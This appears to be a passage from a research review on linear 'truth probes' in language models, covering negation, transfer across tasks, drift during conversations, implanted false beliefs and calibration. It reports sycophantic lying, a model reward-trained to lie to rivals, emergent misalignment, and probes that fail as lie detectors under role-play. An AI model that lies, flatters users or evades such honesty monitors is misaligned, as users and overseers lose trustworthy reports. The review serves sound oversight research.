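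Low hallucination rates and high net scores also have different causes. A model can lower its hallucination rate just by abstaining more, and the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Most of its lead comes from knowing more, and it still often guesses when it doesn't know.

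## Whether there is one truth signal or many

To abstain well, a model needs some internal signal that an answer is right, and the most useful would be a single signal that worked for every kind of statement. Researchers could find it using easy facts, such as which country a city is in, and then apply it to claims that nobody can check. If models have separate signals for geography, arithmetic and flattery, a probe that works for one is unreliable for the others.

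The four views lead to different expectations. If models carry no information about truth, probes must be detecting patterns of wording and should fail when the wording changes. If models represent truth, at least one direction should separate true statements from false ones across subjects and kinds of sentence. If the signal reflects recall, it should be strong for memorised facts and weak for statements whose truth the model has to work out. The view that models guess because guessing is rewarded requires only some signal of uncertainty, so it is compatible with one truth signal or many.

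### Why probes read negations backwards

Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, using Azaria and Mitchell's plain sentences. On scientific facts, the probe from the last layer got 83% right. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it got 41%. They then added the plain versions of the test sentences to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53%. They took this as a sign that the probes had learned a proxy for truth.

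A score of 41% is odd, though. A probe with no information would score about 50%, and one unaffected by the "not" would score about 17%, because it would misclassify every statement it had classified correctly without that word.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, trace the failure to two directions in the activations. A general direction, G, points from false to true in every sentence. A polarity-dependent direction, P, points from false to true in plain sentences but from true to false in negated ones. They approximate the activations for a statement as

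activation = topic average + t × G + t × p × P

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one.

A probe trained only on plain sentences learns the direction G + P, which separates the true ones from the false ones. Suppose that G has length 1, P has length 2, and the two are at right angles. A true plain sentence scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. A true negated sentence has an activation of G − P, so it scores 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −3, and the probe classes it as false. If G had length 2 and P had length 1, the probe would class both sentences correctly.

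| Statement | Activation minus topic average | Score if G = 1 and P = 2 | Score if G = 2 and P = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, plain | G + P | +5 | +5 |
| False, plain | −G − P | −5 | −5 |
| True, negated | G − P | −3 | +3 |
| False, negated | −G + P | +3 | −3 |

Training on equal numbers of plain and negated sentences avoids the problem. The contributions of P then cancel out and the probe learns G.

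To test this, Bürger and colleagues estimated the directions G and P from Llama 3 8B's activations for five topics and applied them to a sixth. G classified both plain and negated statements well, but P misclassified nearly every negated one. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* repeated the test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A direction learned from plain statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on other plain statements but 0.08 on negated ones. A general direction reached 0.95 on the negated statements. The angle between the truth directions for plain and negated statements implies that P was about 1.6 times as long as G in that model.

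To test whether these probes were responding to wording, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the words and letters of the sentences, with no access to a language model, and compared them with Marks and Tegmark's published probe scores. A classifier trained on plain and negated statements about cities got 50% of negated statements about Spanish vocabulary right, no better than guessing. The probes got 96% right with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 99% with the 70-billion-parameter one.

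Probes trained on one form of sentence did much worse. A classifier that used only the wording got 99% of the "larger than" comparisons right, probably because a sentence that begins with a large number is usually true. When Garg applied it to "smaller than" comparisons, it got every one wrong. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter model got only 7% of these right, so it may have learned the same shortcut. The larger model's probe got 55% right.

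The negation failure is therefore good evidence against probes trained on narrow data, but weak evidence that models lack a truth signal. G may not be the only one, though. When Bürger and colleagues removed both G and P from the activations, a probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones, which suggests that there are further signals for particular topics. A probe based on G was also less accurate on unfamiliar sentence structures, scoring 75% on statements joined by "and" or "or", compared with 94% on new topics.

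The same probe did surprisingly well on falsehoods that the model wrote itself. Llama 3 8B played characters such as an estate agent selling a house with termites, sometimes with a reason to lie and sometimes without. The probe classified 95% of the 104 clear replies correctly, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe trained on the same data. The test was small, and one researcher sorted the replies by hand, but it was closer to actual lying than most probe experiments.

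### From early layers to late ones

Bürger and colleagues examined one layer of each model, while Poulis and colleagues examined all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the importance of the two directions changes across layers. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the variation associated with truth and G for about 10%. Since variation grows with the square of length, P was roughly twice as long as G, as in the first numerical example above. This helps explain why their early probes, from layers 4 to 10, had near-zero AUROC on negated sentences.

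At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used for Llama 3 8B, each direction accounted for about a third. A probe for G + P should then score negated sentences near zero whether they are true or false, and it did fail to separate the true ones from the false ones. In the middle layers G became dominant, and probes trained on plain sentences began to work on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions is a stage in the model's processing and not a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

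This seems right, and it helps explain the early signal. In "The city of Paris is not in France", an early signal might register that the two places go together before the model has processed the "not". That signal looks like association, as the recall view predicts, while the later one looks more like truth. The choice of layer could also explain some of the failures that Bao and colleagues attributed to weaker models.

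### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder to check while keeping the subject the same. Some statements listed several cities and said exactly how many were in a given country. With two cities, the model can compare two facts, and the truth signal appeared as early as it did for single facts. With five cities, the signal appeared late and was weaker. A probe trained on the two-city statements had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city ones. One trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so some information about truth was still present, but in a different direction from the one that worked for shorter lists. The decline began with lists of three.

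Arithmetic followed a similar pattern. A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities. Similar wording or memorised facts about places would hardly explain that result. But probes trained on one operation did much worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three. A probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

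The simplest explanation is that the signal depends on whether the model has worked out the answer by the end of the sentence. A person also can't tell whether "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" is true until they have done the sum. If so, the weak signal reflects a limit on what a small model can compute in one pass, and doesn't show that truth in arithmetic differs from truth in geography. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether their models, which had at most 9 billion parameters, could answer the harder questions. Current models usually write out their working, which gives them many more steps to compute an answer.

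Poulis and colleagues also found that when they put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without the question. Probes trained on sums with two operations had transferred only weakly to statements about cities, but with the question added they reached an average AUROC of 0.96. The model may assess a statement more fully when asked to judge it.

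### What right angles between probes show

Some researchers have concluded from such angles that models have many unrelated truth signals. They measure the angle with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) examined five models and compared each one's directions for correct answers on school science, biology and common misconceptions. No cosine was above 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found nearly perpendicular directions.

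Two probes can be at right angles and still agree about almost every statement. Suppose a model has two activations that vary independently, and two probes weight them (1, 1) and (1, −1). The cosine between the probes is 0, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. If the first activation has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, the correlation between the probes' scores is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.98. The second activation hardly varies, so giving it opposite weights makes little difference to the scores.

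Real activations also vary much more along some directions than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, therefore uses a version of cosine similarity that accounts for this variation and amounts to the correlation between two probes' scores. It predicted almost perfectly how well a probe trained on one dataset would do on another (an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). This is partly to be expected, because if a probe trained on a dataset classifies it well, any other probe that gives nearly the same scores must do so too.

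A probe's failure to transfer between tasks is better evidence for many truth signals than the angles between probe directions are. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, even a probe trained on several tasks did much worse on a task it hadn't seen. But *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that they did transfer to new tasks. The number of datasets may explain the difference. What the probes were trained to predict may also matter, because those in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* predicted whether a model's own answers were correct. A probe can do that partly by learning which questions in a task are hard, and what makes a question hard differs from task to task.

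*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that negation and a change of dataset caused problems for probes, but a change of register left the truth direction largely intact. This suggests that the probes did not depend heavily on style.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues ran the broadest test, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. They collected statements that were true by definition, true as a matter of fact, logically valid, true in a work of fiction, or ethically acceptable, along with false or unacceptable counterparts. A probe trained on any one of these types generally worked well on the other four.

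This supports a shared signal, but the signal may be broader than truth. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only in a novel. The ethical examples describe behaviour, such as telling a jury the correct information, and are labelled by whether it is acceptable. So the probe could again be tracking whether an informed person would accept a sentence or approve of the behaviour it describes. Such a signal would separate facts about Frodo from mistakes about him, which Shanahan's example left open, but it wouldn't separate fiction from reality.

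The same probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55. To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked science and mathematics questions twice. The second time, the user claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and suggested an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. But the model may have switched because it treated an expert's suggestion as evidence, as a sensible person sometimes would. If so, it wasn't lying, and a truth probe should not flag it.

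Post-training seems to make it even harder for probes trained on other kinds of truth to detect sycophantic lies. These probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on such lies in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.62 in the 70-billion chat version and 0.59 in the 8-billion one. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, although a correlation can't show which change caused the other.

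A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, including both kinds of lie. The paper concludes that a general truth direction exists and that narrow training fails to find it. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a linear probe always has a single direction, even when it combines separate signals. Suppose one activation is +1 for true facts, −1 for false ones and 0 in conversations with an expert, while another is +1 for true statements in those conversations, −1 for false ones and 0 elsewhere. A probe that adds the two activations would classify both sets perfectly, although the model has two signals that are never active together. Only testing the probe on a kind of statement absent from its training data can distinguish a general signal from a combination of separate ones.

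Ying and colleagues give the best-supported answer so far to whether there is one truth signal or many, though it is a partial one. They removed directions from the activations one at a time and found several, at right angles to each other, that each worked across all the datasets. After removing these, they still found directions that worked on one dataset but were close to chance on the others. So there are both general and specific signals, and others in between that cover some kinds of truth but not all.

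It is less clear which of these the model uses. Ying and colleagues found small steering effects when they measured how much an 8-billion-parameter Llama model preferred the right answer to a wrong one of the same type on 1,024 factual questions. Steering with directions for particular kinds of truth multiplied the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 1.05 on average, and steering with the general direction multiplied it by about 0.93. Both effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly preferred the right answer. The general direction may have lowered the ratio because it came partly from the sycophancy data, since a direction for sycophancy alone lowered it even more.

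A general direction from simpler data did better in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered 16 models along directions from four probes and measured how much the probability of correct words changed compared with random ones. The general direction, which came from Bürger and colleagues' method, had nearly the largest effect of the four. The failure of one general direction is therefore not a reason to think that all of them are useless for steering.

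### Truth or obedience

Ying and colleagues' other set of lies, which they call expectation-inverted, has a more basic problem. They put an instruction before ordinary true and false statements: "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." They then counted the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest, because the user now expects falsehoods.

These labels record whether the model did as it was told. A probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would rank every statement the wrong way round and have an AUROC of 0, while one that perfectly tracked obedience would have an AUROC of 1. The actual AUROC was about 0.55. The instruction may have weakened the truth signal, or the probes may have partly tracked both truth and obedience. The probe trained on the inverted set scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, as expected if it had partly learned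 to score true statements lower. Failure on the inverted set is therefore not evidence that a probe doesn't track truth, and a probe that succeeds on both that set and ordinary statements must be using more than literal truth.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to separate truth from obedience. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and tells it to report that value truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. The true answer and the prescribed answer are therefore the same with allies and opposite with rivals, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be tracking either one.

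Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true value as its label, had an AUROC of 1, so the first probe's failure did not show that the model had lost or hidden the truth. Training on both kinds of example also fixed the similar problem with negated statements.

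The prompt stated the secret value, so the second probe may have found only a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore ran a version in which the model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities. The probe was at chance until layer 16 and then rose to an AUROC of 1, which is evidence against simple copying, though the model lied less reliably in that test. Steering the reward-trained Gemma along the recovered direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so there is little sign that this direction controlled the answer, even though the information was present.

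### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most probes must class every statement as true or false, even one the model knows nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this with invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes trained on true and false statements often confidently classed such sentences as true or false.

Their alternative trains three probes, one each for true, false and neither, and converts the three scores into probabilities. It also examines every token instead of only the last, because the relevant information may appear as soon as the sentence names the country. It then uses labelled examples to produce a set of verdicts that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. If the set contains two verdicts, the result is uncertain. In models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this method transferred between cities,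 medicines and word definitions better than the two-way probes did.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and inferred that models don't represent truth and falsehood along a single line. The training set-up alone could produce this result. Suppose true statements sit at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and unknown ones at (0, 1), so that truth lies on one line and familiarity on another. The direction from the average of the other two groups to the true statements is (1.5, −0.5), and the corresponding direction for false statements is (−1.5, −0.5). The cosine between them is −0.8, whereas exact opposites would give −1.

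The third signal is probably real, but "neither" may be the wrong name for it. A statement about an invented city is false or meaningless, depending on one's philosophy of language, and the model can detect that the names are unfamiliar. This fits the recall view, and the signal is useful for deciding when to abstain. It would not help with a wrong answer about Obama's birthplace, where every name is familiar. Sentences with real names and no settled truth value, such as predictions or disputed claims, would better test whether models represent a third category.

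### An argument that no probe can capture truth

Some sentences cause problems for truth probes for a reason unrelated to what the model knows. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define truth for all of its own sentences. Jansma's *Truth is not a direction* applies the idea to probes, using the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

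A probe must mislabel a sentence that says the probe will label it FALSE. If the probe labels the sentence TRUE, the sentence is false, and if the probe labels it FALSE, the sentence is true. English can describe any probe researchers can build, so every such probe must get at least one sentence wrong.

Allowing degrees of truth resolves some self-referential paradoxes but not others. If truth runs from 0 to 1, "This sentence is not true" can score 0.5, because its score x must equal 1 − x. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" has no consistent score. If it scores below 0.5, it is simply true and should score 1. If it scores 0.5 or above, it is simply false and should score 0.

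The argument is sound, but it applies only to sentences that refer, directly or indirectly, to the probe's own verdicts. Tarski's theorem doesn't prevent a probe from being right about every other sentence, such as "Volvo Buses makes the Volvo B58". The argument also applies equally to linear probes, more complicated probes and people. A person can't correctly judge the sentence "You will judge this sentence to be false", but can still tell whether Paris is in France. The argument doesn't favour many signals over one either, because a sentence can also refer to the verdicts of a combination of probes.

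Jansma also built a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B. Its scores for the paradoxical sentences were erratic, but it handled "This sentence is written in English" correctly, so self-reference alone wasn't the problem. The probe got 34 of 36 ordinary test sentences right, and both mistakes were in arithmetic. Jansma accepts that probes remain useful, and those two mistakes are a better guide than the paradox to their limits on ordinary facts.

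## Whether the truth signal survives a change of context

Researchers usually train truth probes on single sentences, but people use chatbots in long conversations, where a user may have argued with the model, misinformed it or asked it to play a character. If a probe's classification of a claim reverses during a conversation although the facts haven't changed, the model's belief may have changed, or the probe may have been tracking something other than belief all along, such as the answer that fits the conversation. Either would be a problem for anyone using the probe to detect falsehoods.

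### A direction that reversed during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mostly on Gemma 3 27B. They used yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with "yes" the right answer to half of them. They gave the model each question with each answer, recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No", and trained a linear probe to pick out the right answers. They then summarised how well the probe separated right from wrong:

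margin = Σ (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

The sum is over all the questions, and each score is the probe's output before the sigmoid. If the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question adds −3, because the wrong answer now has the higher score.

In the first test, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The script then included two absurd replies from the model, one of which was that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. The margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the replies. A direction for ethics, found in the same way, also reversed. As in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, the probes had probably learned to detect the expected answer rather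 than the true or ethical one. The remedy was also similar. Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data, with the true answers still labelled as true.

The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. The researchers pasted two scripted conversations into Gemma's context as though Gemma had written the replies. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends up calling itself a god. By the end, the margin was negative for questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), but roughly unchanged for general science questions. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers to each set of questions changed in much the same way.

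| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

A monitor that relied on this direction would therefore have missed the falsehoods the conversation had produced. The consciousness result is less clear-cut than the chakras one, because philosophers disagree about the right answers. The study also covers only a few conversations. But a live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had a similar result, so the effect doesn't depend on pasted scripts. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so it may not go away as models grow.

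### Role-play and its rivals

Lampinen and colleagues think the signal changes because the model is playing a role. Their best evidence is a scripted argument in which one copy of a model says it is conscious and another denies it. The signal swung back and forth as Gemma took each side, which would be strange if the model were being persuaded. Fiction had a much weaker effect. When Gemma's context showed it writing a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the signal hardly moved, and a story about a language model becoming conscious moved it only a little more. In the chakras conversation, the researchers added a final exchange in which the user called the conversation an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin then moved a good part of the way back, but stayed below zero.

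Alternatively, the model may treat earlier messages as evidence. That would explain why a story has little effect, since a story isn't evidence about the sun. It wouldn't explain the swings in the scripted argument, unless the model gave more weight to the evidence for whichever side it was on.

Another possibility is that the meaning of the question has changed. Someone who asks an actor during a play "Are you the king of Denmark?" may be asking about the character, in which case "yes" is the right answer. If Gemma interprets "Do you experience qualia?" as a question about its character, its beliefs and the probe may both still be accurate. This fits the drop in accuracy on questions about the model's identity after the chakras conversation. It fits questions about chakras less well, unless the model also interprets those as questions about the character's world.

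Another possibility is that the probe still tracks the expected answer. The opposite-day examples trained it to ignore an explicit instruction to invert answers, but none of its training data showed a character whose sincere opinions were false. This is close to the role-play explanation. As in the astrology forum example, a model may represent both what a character thinks and what is true. The direction in Gemma may be closer to what the character thinks, and there could be a separate signal for what is true.

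Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that, when used to steer Gemma, pushed it towards "yes" on chakra questions with no earlier conversation, but towards "no" after the chakras conversation. They had to read this direction just before the answer, whereas the signal that reversed comes from the answer itself, so the experiment didn't test whether that signal affects what Gemma writes.

### Personas that barely move the signal

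*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that playing a character usually changes a model's words much more than its truth signal. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B take on 15 historical personas, including Darwin, and scored false statements that the persona would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training the model on 300 answers in character raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05, although the model then identified itself as the character 98% of the time. Prompts and examples in the context also had little effect on the scores.

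Deeper training had a larger effect. Training a model on a written description of a character, and on its own reflections as that character, raised the scores by 0.12. Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly, caused the largest change, raising the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. When users challenged false claims, the misaligned model defended them 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the model trained on 300 answers. The model with the deeper character training defended its claims 62% of the time, even though its scores had changed less than the misaligned model's, so the probe only roughly predicts how firmly a model will defend a claim.

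These results conflict with the Gemma results less than they seem to. Under prompting, the role did affect the signal: in all 15 cases, false claims the persona would have accepted scored higher than false claims on the same topics it would have rejected. The remaining difference may come from what the model appeared to have said already. Gemma's context contained statements about chakras that appeared to be its own, whereas the examples given to Llama were mostly about the character's life and didn't assert the claims under test. Where the activations are read probably matters less. Sturgeon and colleagues read them from statements in the user's turn but got similar results from the model's turn.

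### Relabelling invented and fictional claims

Another way to test stability is to change which statements count as true. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) used two kinds of statements that are neither true nor false in the real world, some fictional ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and others about invented things ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). The researchers retrained a probe with one of these groups labelled as true and counted how many real truths it stopped accepting. If the original probe accepts 1,000 true statements and the retrained probe rejects 20 of them, the retraction rate is 2%.

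Across 21 models, the median rates stayed below 2% for statements about cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions, so the boundary between true and not true moved only slightly. For medicines and definitions, relabelling invented claims often moved it at least as much as relabelling fictional ones. The effects were much larger when the researchers prompted the models with 100 fictional or invented claims before a true statement and asked whether the statement was true, false or neither. For cities, the median retraction rate was just over 50% after invented claims, compared with 17% to 27% after fictional ones.

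The two experiments test different things, so together they don't show that a model's internal sense of truth is stable and only its answers are fragile. In the probing experiment, the model never read the invented claims before the true ones. Only the probe's labels changed, while the activations stayed the same. The low rates therefore show that true statements are well separated from invented ones, but not that the signal survives a change of context. An experiment comparable to the prompting one would apply an unchanged probe to true statements after the model had read the 100 claims. The prompting result may also partly reflect caution, since "neither" counted as a retraction, and 100 claims about places that don't exist are a reason to doubt the next one.

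### Consistent answers that collapse

A model can answer a question correctly every time and still get it wrong when given misleading context. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-30B on 995 questions it had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. With misleading context added, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model reliably named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when several other AI agents agreed on that name.

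They propose that a firmly held fact should come with knowledge of related facts, such as the rest of Viana's career. Their neighbourhood score is

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is how often the model answers the main question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the same figures for m related questions. If a model always gets the main question right but gets two related ones right 90% and 40% of the time, its score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Someone who only checked the main answer would give it 1.

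The score predicts fragility, though not perfectly. When other agents gave misleading information, Qwen3's accuracy fell to 82.4% on roughly the third of questions with the highest scores and to 70.8% on those with the lowest. Both figures are far above the 33.8% from the first experiment, so that result is a severe case rather than a typical one. Asking the model to reconsider brought accuracy back to 90.4% and 83.5% respectively. The model could often still produce the right answer after giving a wrong one, which looks more like deference than a change of belief.

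In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) developed a similar measure from activations. They used a probe to score conditional sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P is a statement that the probe classes as believed and x is another that it doesn't class as false. The stability of P is the share of these sentences in which its score stays above a threshold. They then challenged the models' answers and compared beliefs that had started with similar probe scores. The less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the difference was clearly above zero in only 11. Stability therefore seems to predict how well a belief withstands challenge, but only weakly. High stability isn't always good, because a false belief that survived all evidence against it would get a perfect score.

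Neither experiment tracked the truth signal while the answers were changing. *Not One Belief* (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-7B by training a probe on the first turn of a conversation and applying it unchanged to later turns. The probe's output moved with the answer the model kept. In this model at least, the signal seems to follow the answer rather than continue to track the truth when the answer changes.

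### Training false facts into a model

If a conversation can change the truth signal without changing the belief, a useful comparison is a case where the belief has more plausibly changed. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to make Llama 3.3 70B believe false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The first was a persuasive system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. The second edited the parameters associated with particular facts. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, including articles and textbook passages, that took the claim for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

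The researchers tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether a truth probe classified the claim as true. Editing the model's parameters did badly on all three tests. Prompting and training on documents both led the model to use the false temperature in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. For most claims, both methods also caused the standard truth probe to rate the false claim as true and the original fact as false. But prompted models often gave up the claim when another model argued against it, while models trained on documents usually defended it unless it contradicted something basic. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but still identified it as an error when asked to find mistakes in a text.

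A reversed reading on a truth probe is therefore weak evidence of a settled belief, because a prompt can reverse the reading without making the model very resistant to argument. The prompted models may still have believed the claim, since people also drop recently acquired beliefs when somebody argues well against them.

The researchers then looked for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from real facts, this time in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and found one that worked for most of the falsehoods. Among claims implanted by training on synthetic documents, it failed for those about events after the model's original training data ended and for three of the five fairly plausible claims about earlier events. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the direction picked up on this difference, so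 its successes may not show that the model disbelieved the falsehoods.

Training a new model for every claim is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that believes whatever appears in a labelled slot in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each fact in the slot before its document, then tested it on new facts. On simple questions, the original model presented the new fact as its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt, in 9% of replies. That share rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. When challenged, the trained model still abandoned the fact more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

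To check whether the trained model was only going along with the prompt, the researchers used a tool that translates activations into words and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these words appeared much more often when the slot held a false fact than when it was empty. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely for false facts as for true ones. This is some evidence that the trained model really took the facts to be true, but the training also reduced the count for false statements outside the slot, so it may have partly suppressed the signal for falsity in general. In a further stage, the researchers rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. They note that this could simply teach a model not to mention where it got the fact.

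### A changed belief or a probe that no longer measures it

For document training, a changed belief is the better explanation in the most plausible cases, because the model's use of the claim, its replies to challenges and the probe results all agree. In the conversations with Gemma, the probe had probably stopped measuring belief, if it ever did. The signal reversed as fast as the script switched sides, and only on topics where the model was playing a role. A signal that means different things in different conversations would also fail Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of uniformity.

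Independent evidence suggests that context can mislead probes. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that adding context changes the direction and relative size of the difference between true and false statements, to a degree that varies by layer. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B fourteen differently worded system prompts and trained a new probe for each. With rivals, these probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.08 to 1, as if some prompts had reversed the truth signal. A probe trained on another prompt and left unchanged never fell below 0.875. Lampinen and colleagues also left their probe unchanged, so retraining can't explain their result. But Jayabahu's comparison shows that two probes can both be perfect in ordinary conditions and then disagree completely about the same activations.

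An experiment to separate the two readings could start with a conversation in which the model plays a baker who insists on 450°F, until the original probe favours that temperature. The researchers would then train a second probe inside similar role-plays on other subjects, using statements labelled by their truth, including many that the character gets wrong. They would also give the model a practical task outside the role, such as programming a real oven, without hinting that anything it had said was false. Such a hint would be new evidence and might itself change the model's view.

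| Test | If the belief has changed | If the original probe no longer measures belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second probe, trained within role-plays | Favours 450°F | Favours 350°F |
| Oven program written outside the role | Uses 450°F | Uses 350°F |
| Steering along the original direction during the oven task | Changes the temperature | Has little effect |

The second probe wouldn't be enough by itself, because it might recover 350°F even from a model that had really stopped believing that figure, just as a person who stops believing something usually remembers what the textbooks say. The oven program and the steering test matter more because they show which temperature the model acts on. For comparison, researchers should run the same tests on a model trained on documents about 450°F cakes, the nearest thing they have to a model with a known false belief. *Social Priors* (2026) adds a useful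 check for such models, which is to negate each claim. This should lower the probe's score for claims the model really believes and raise it for claims the model rejects.

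## Whether models can detect their own errors

Most chatbot users can notice whether the model sounds unsure, declines to answer or takes back something it has written, but they can't probe its activations. A model that confidently states a falsehood may have no information that the statement is wrong, or it may have that information and fail to use it. The difference matters for improving the model, because training it to express doubt will help only if it has some internal signal of doubt. Researchers have looked for such a signal in models' stated confidence, their activations and their responses to mistakes in their own replies.

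### Confidence and abstention

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. Suppose three models give the same answers to 100 questions, with 45 of the 50 easy ones right and 15 of the 50 hard ones, and differ only in their stated confidence.

| Model | Confidence on easy questions | Confidence on hard questions | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | AUROC | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points |
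| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discerning | 90% | 30% | 0 | 0.81 | 30 |
| Uniform | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 80% | 29.5 points | 0.81 | −60 |

The AUROC measures how well stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, with ties counting as half. For the last column, each model answers only if it is more than 75% confident, the threshold that matches a penalty of 3. The discerning model answers the easy questions and scores 45 − 5 × 3 = 30. The uniform model never answers, and the overconfident one always does.

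The uniform model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The overconfident model's confidence does this as well as the discerning model's, despite being badly calibrated. Anyone who knew the overconfident model's record could correct for this by reading its "80%" as 30%, but no such correction would help with the uniform model.

The best-known early test is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath and colleagues showed models their own answers and recorded the probability the models gave to the word "True". *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that models can accurately estimate whether their multiple-choice answers are right. Multiple choice is a favourable case, though, because the right answer is always among the options.

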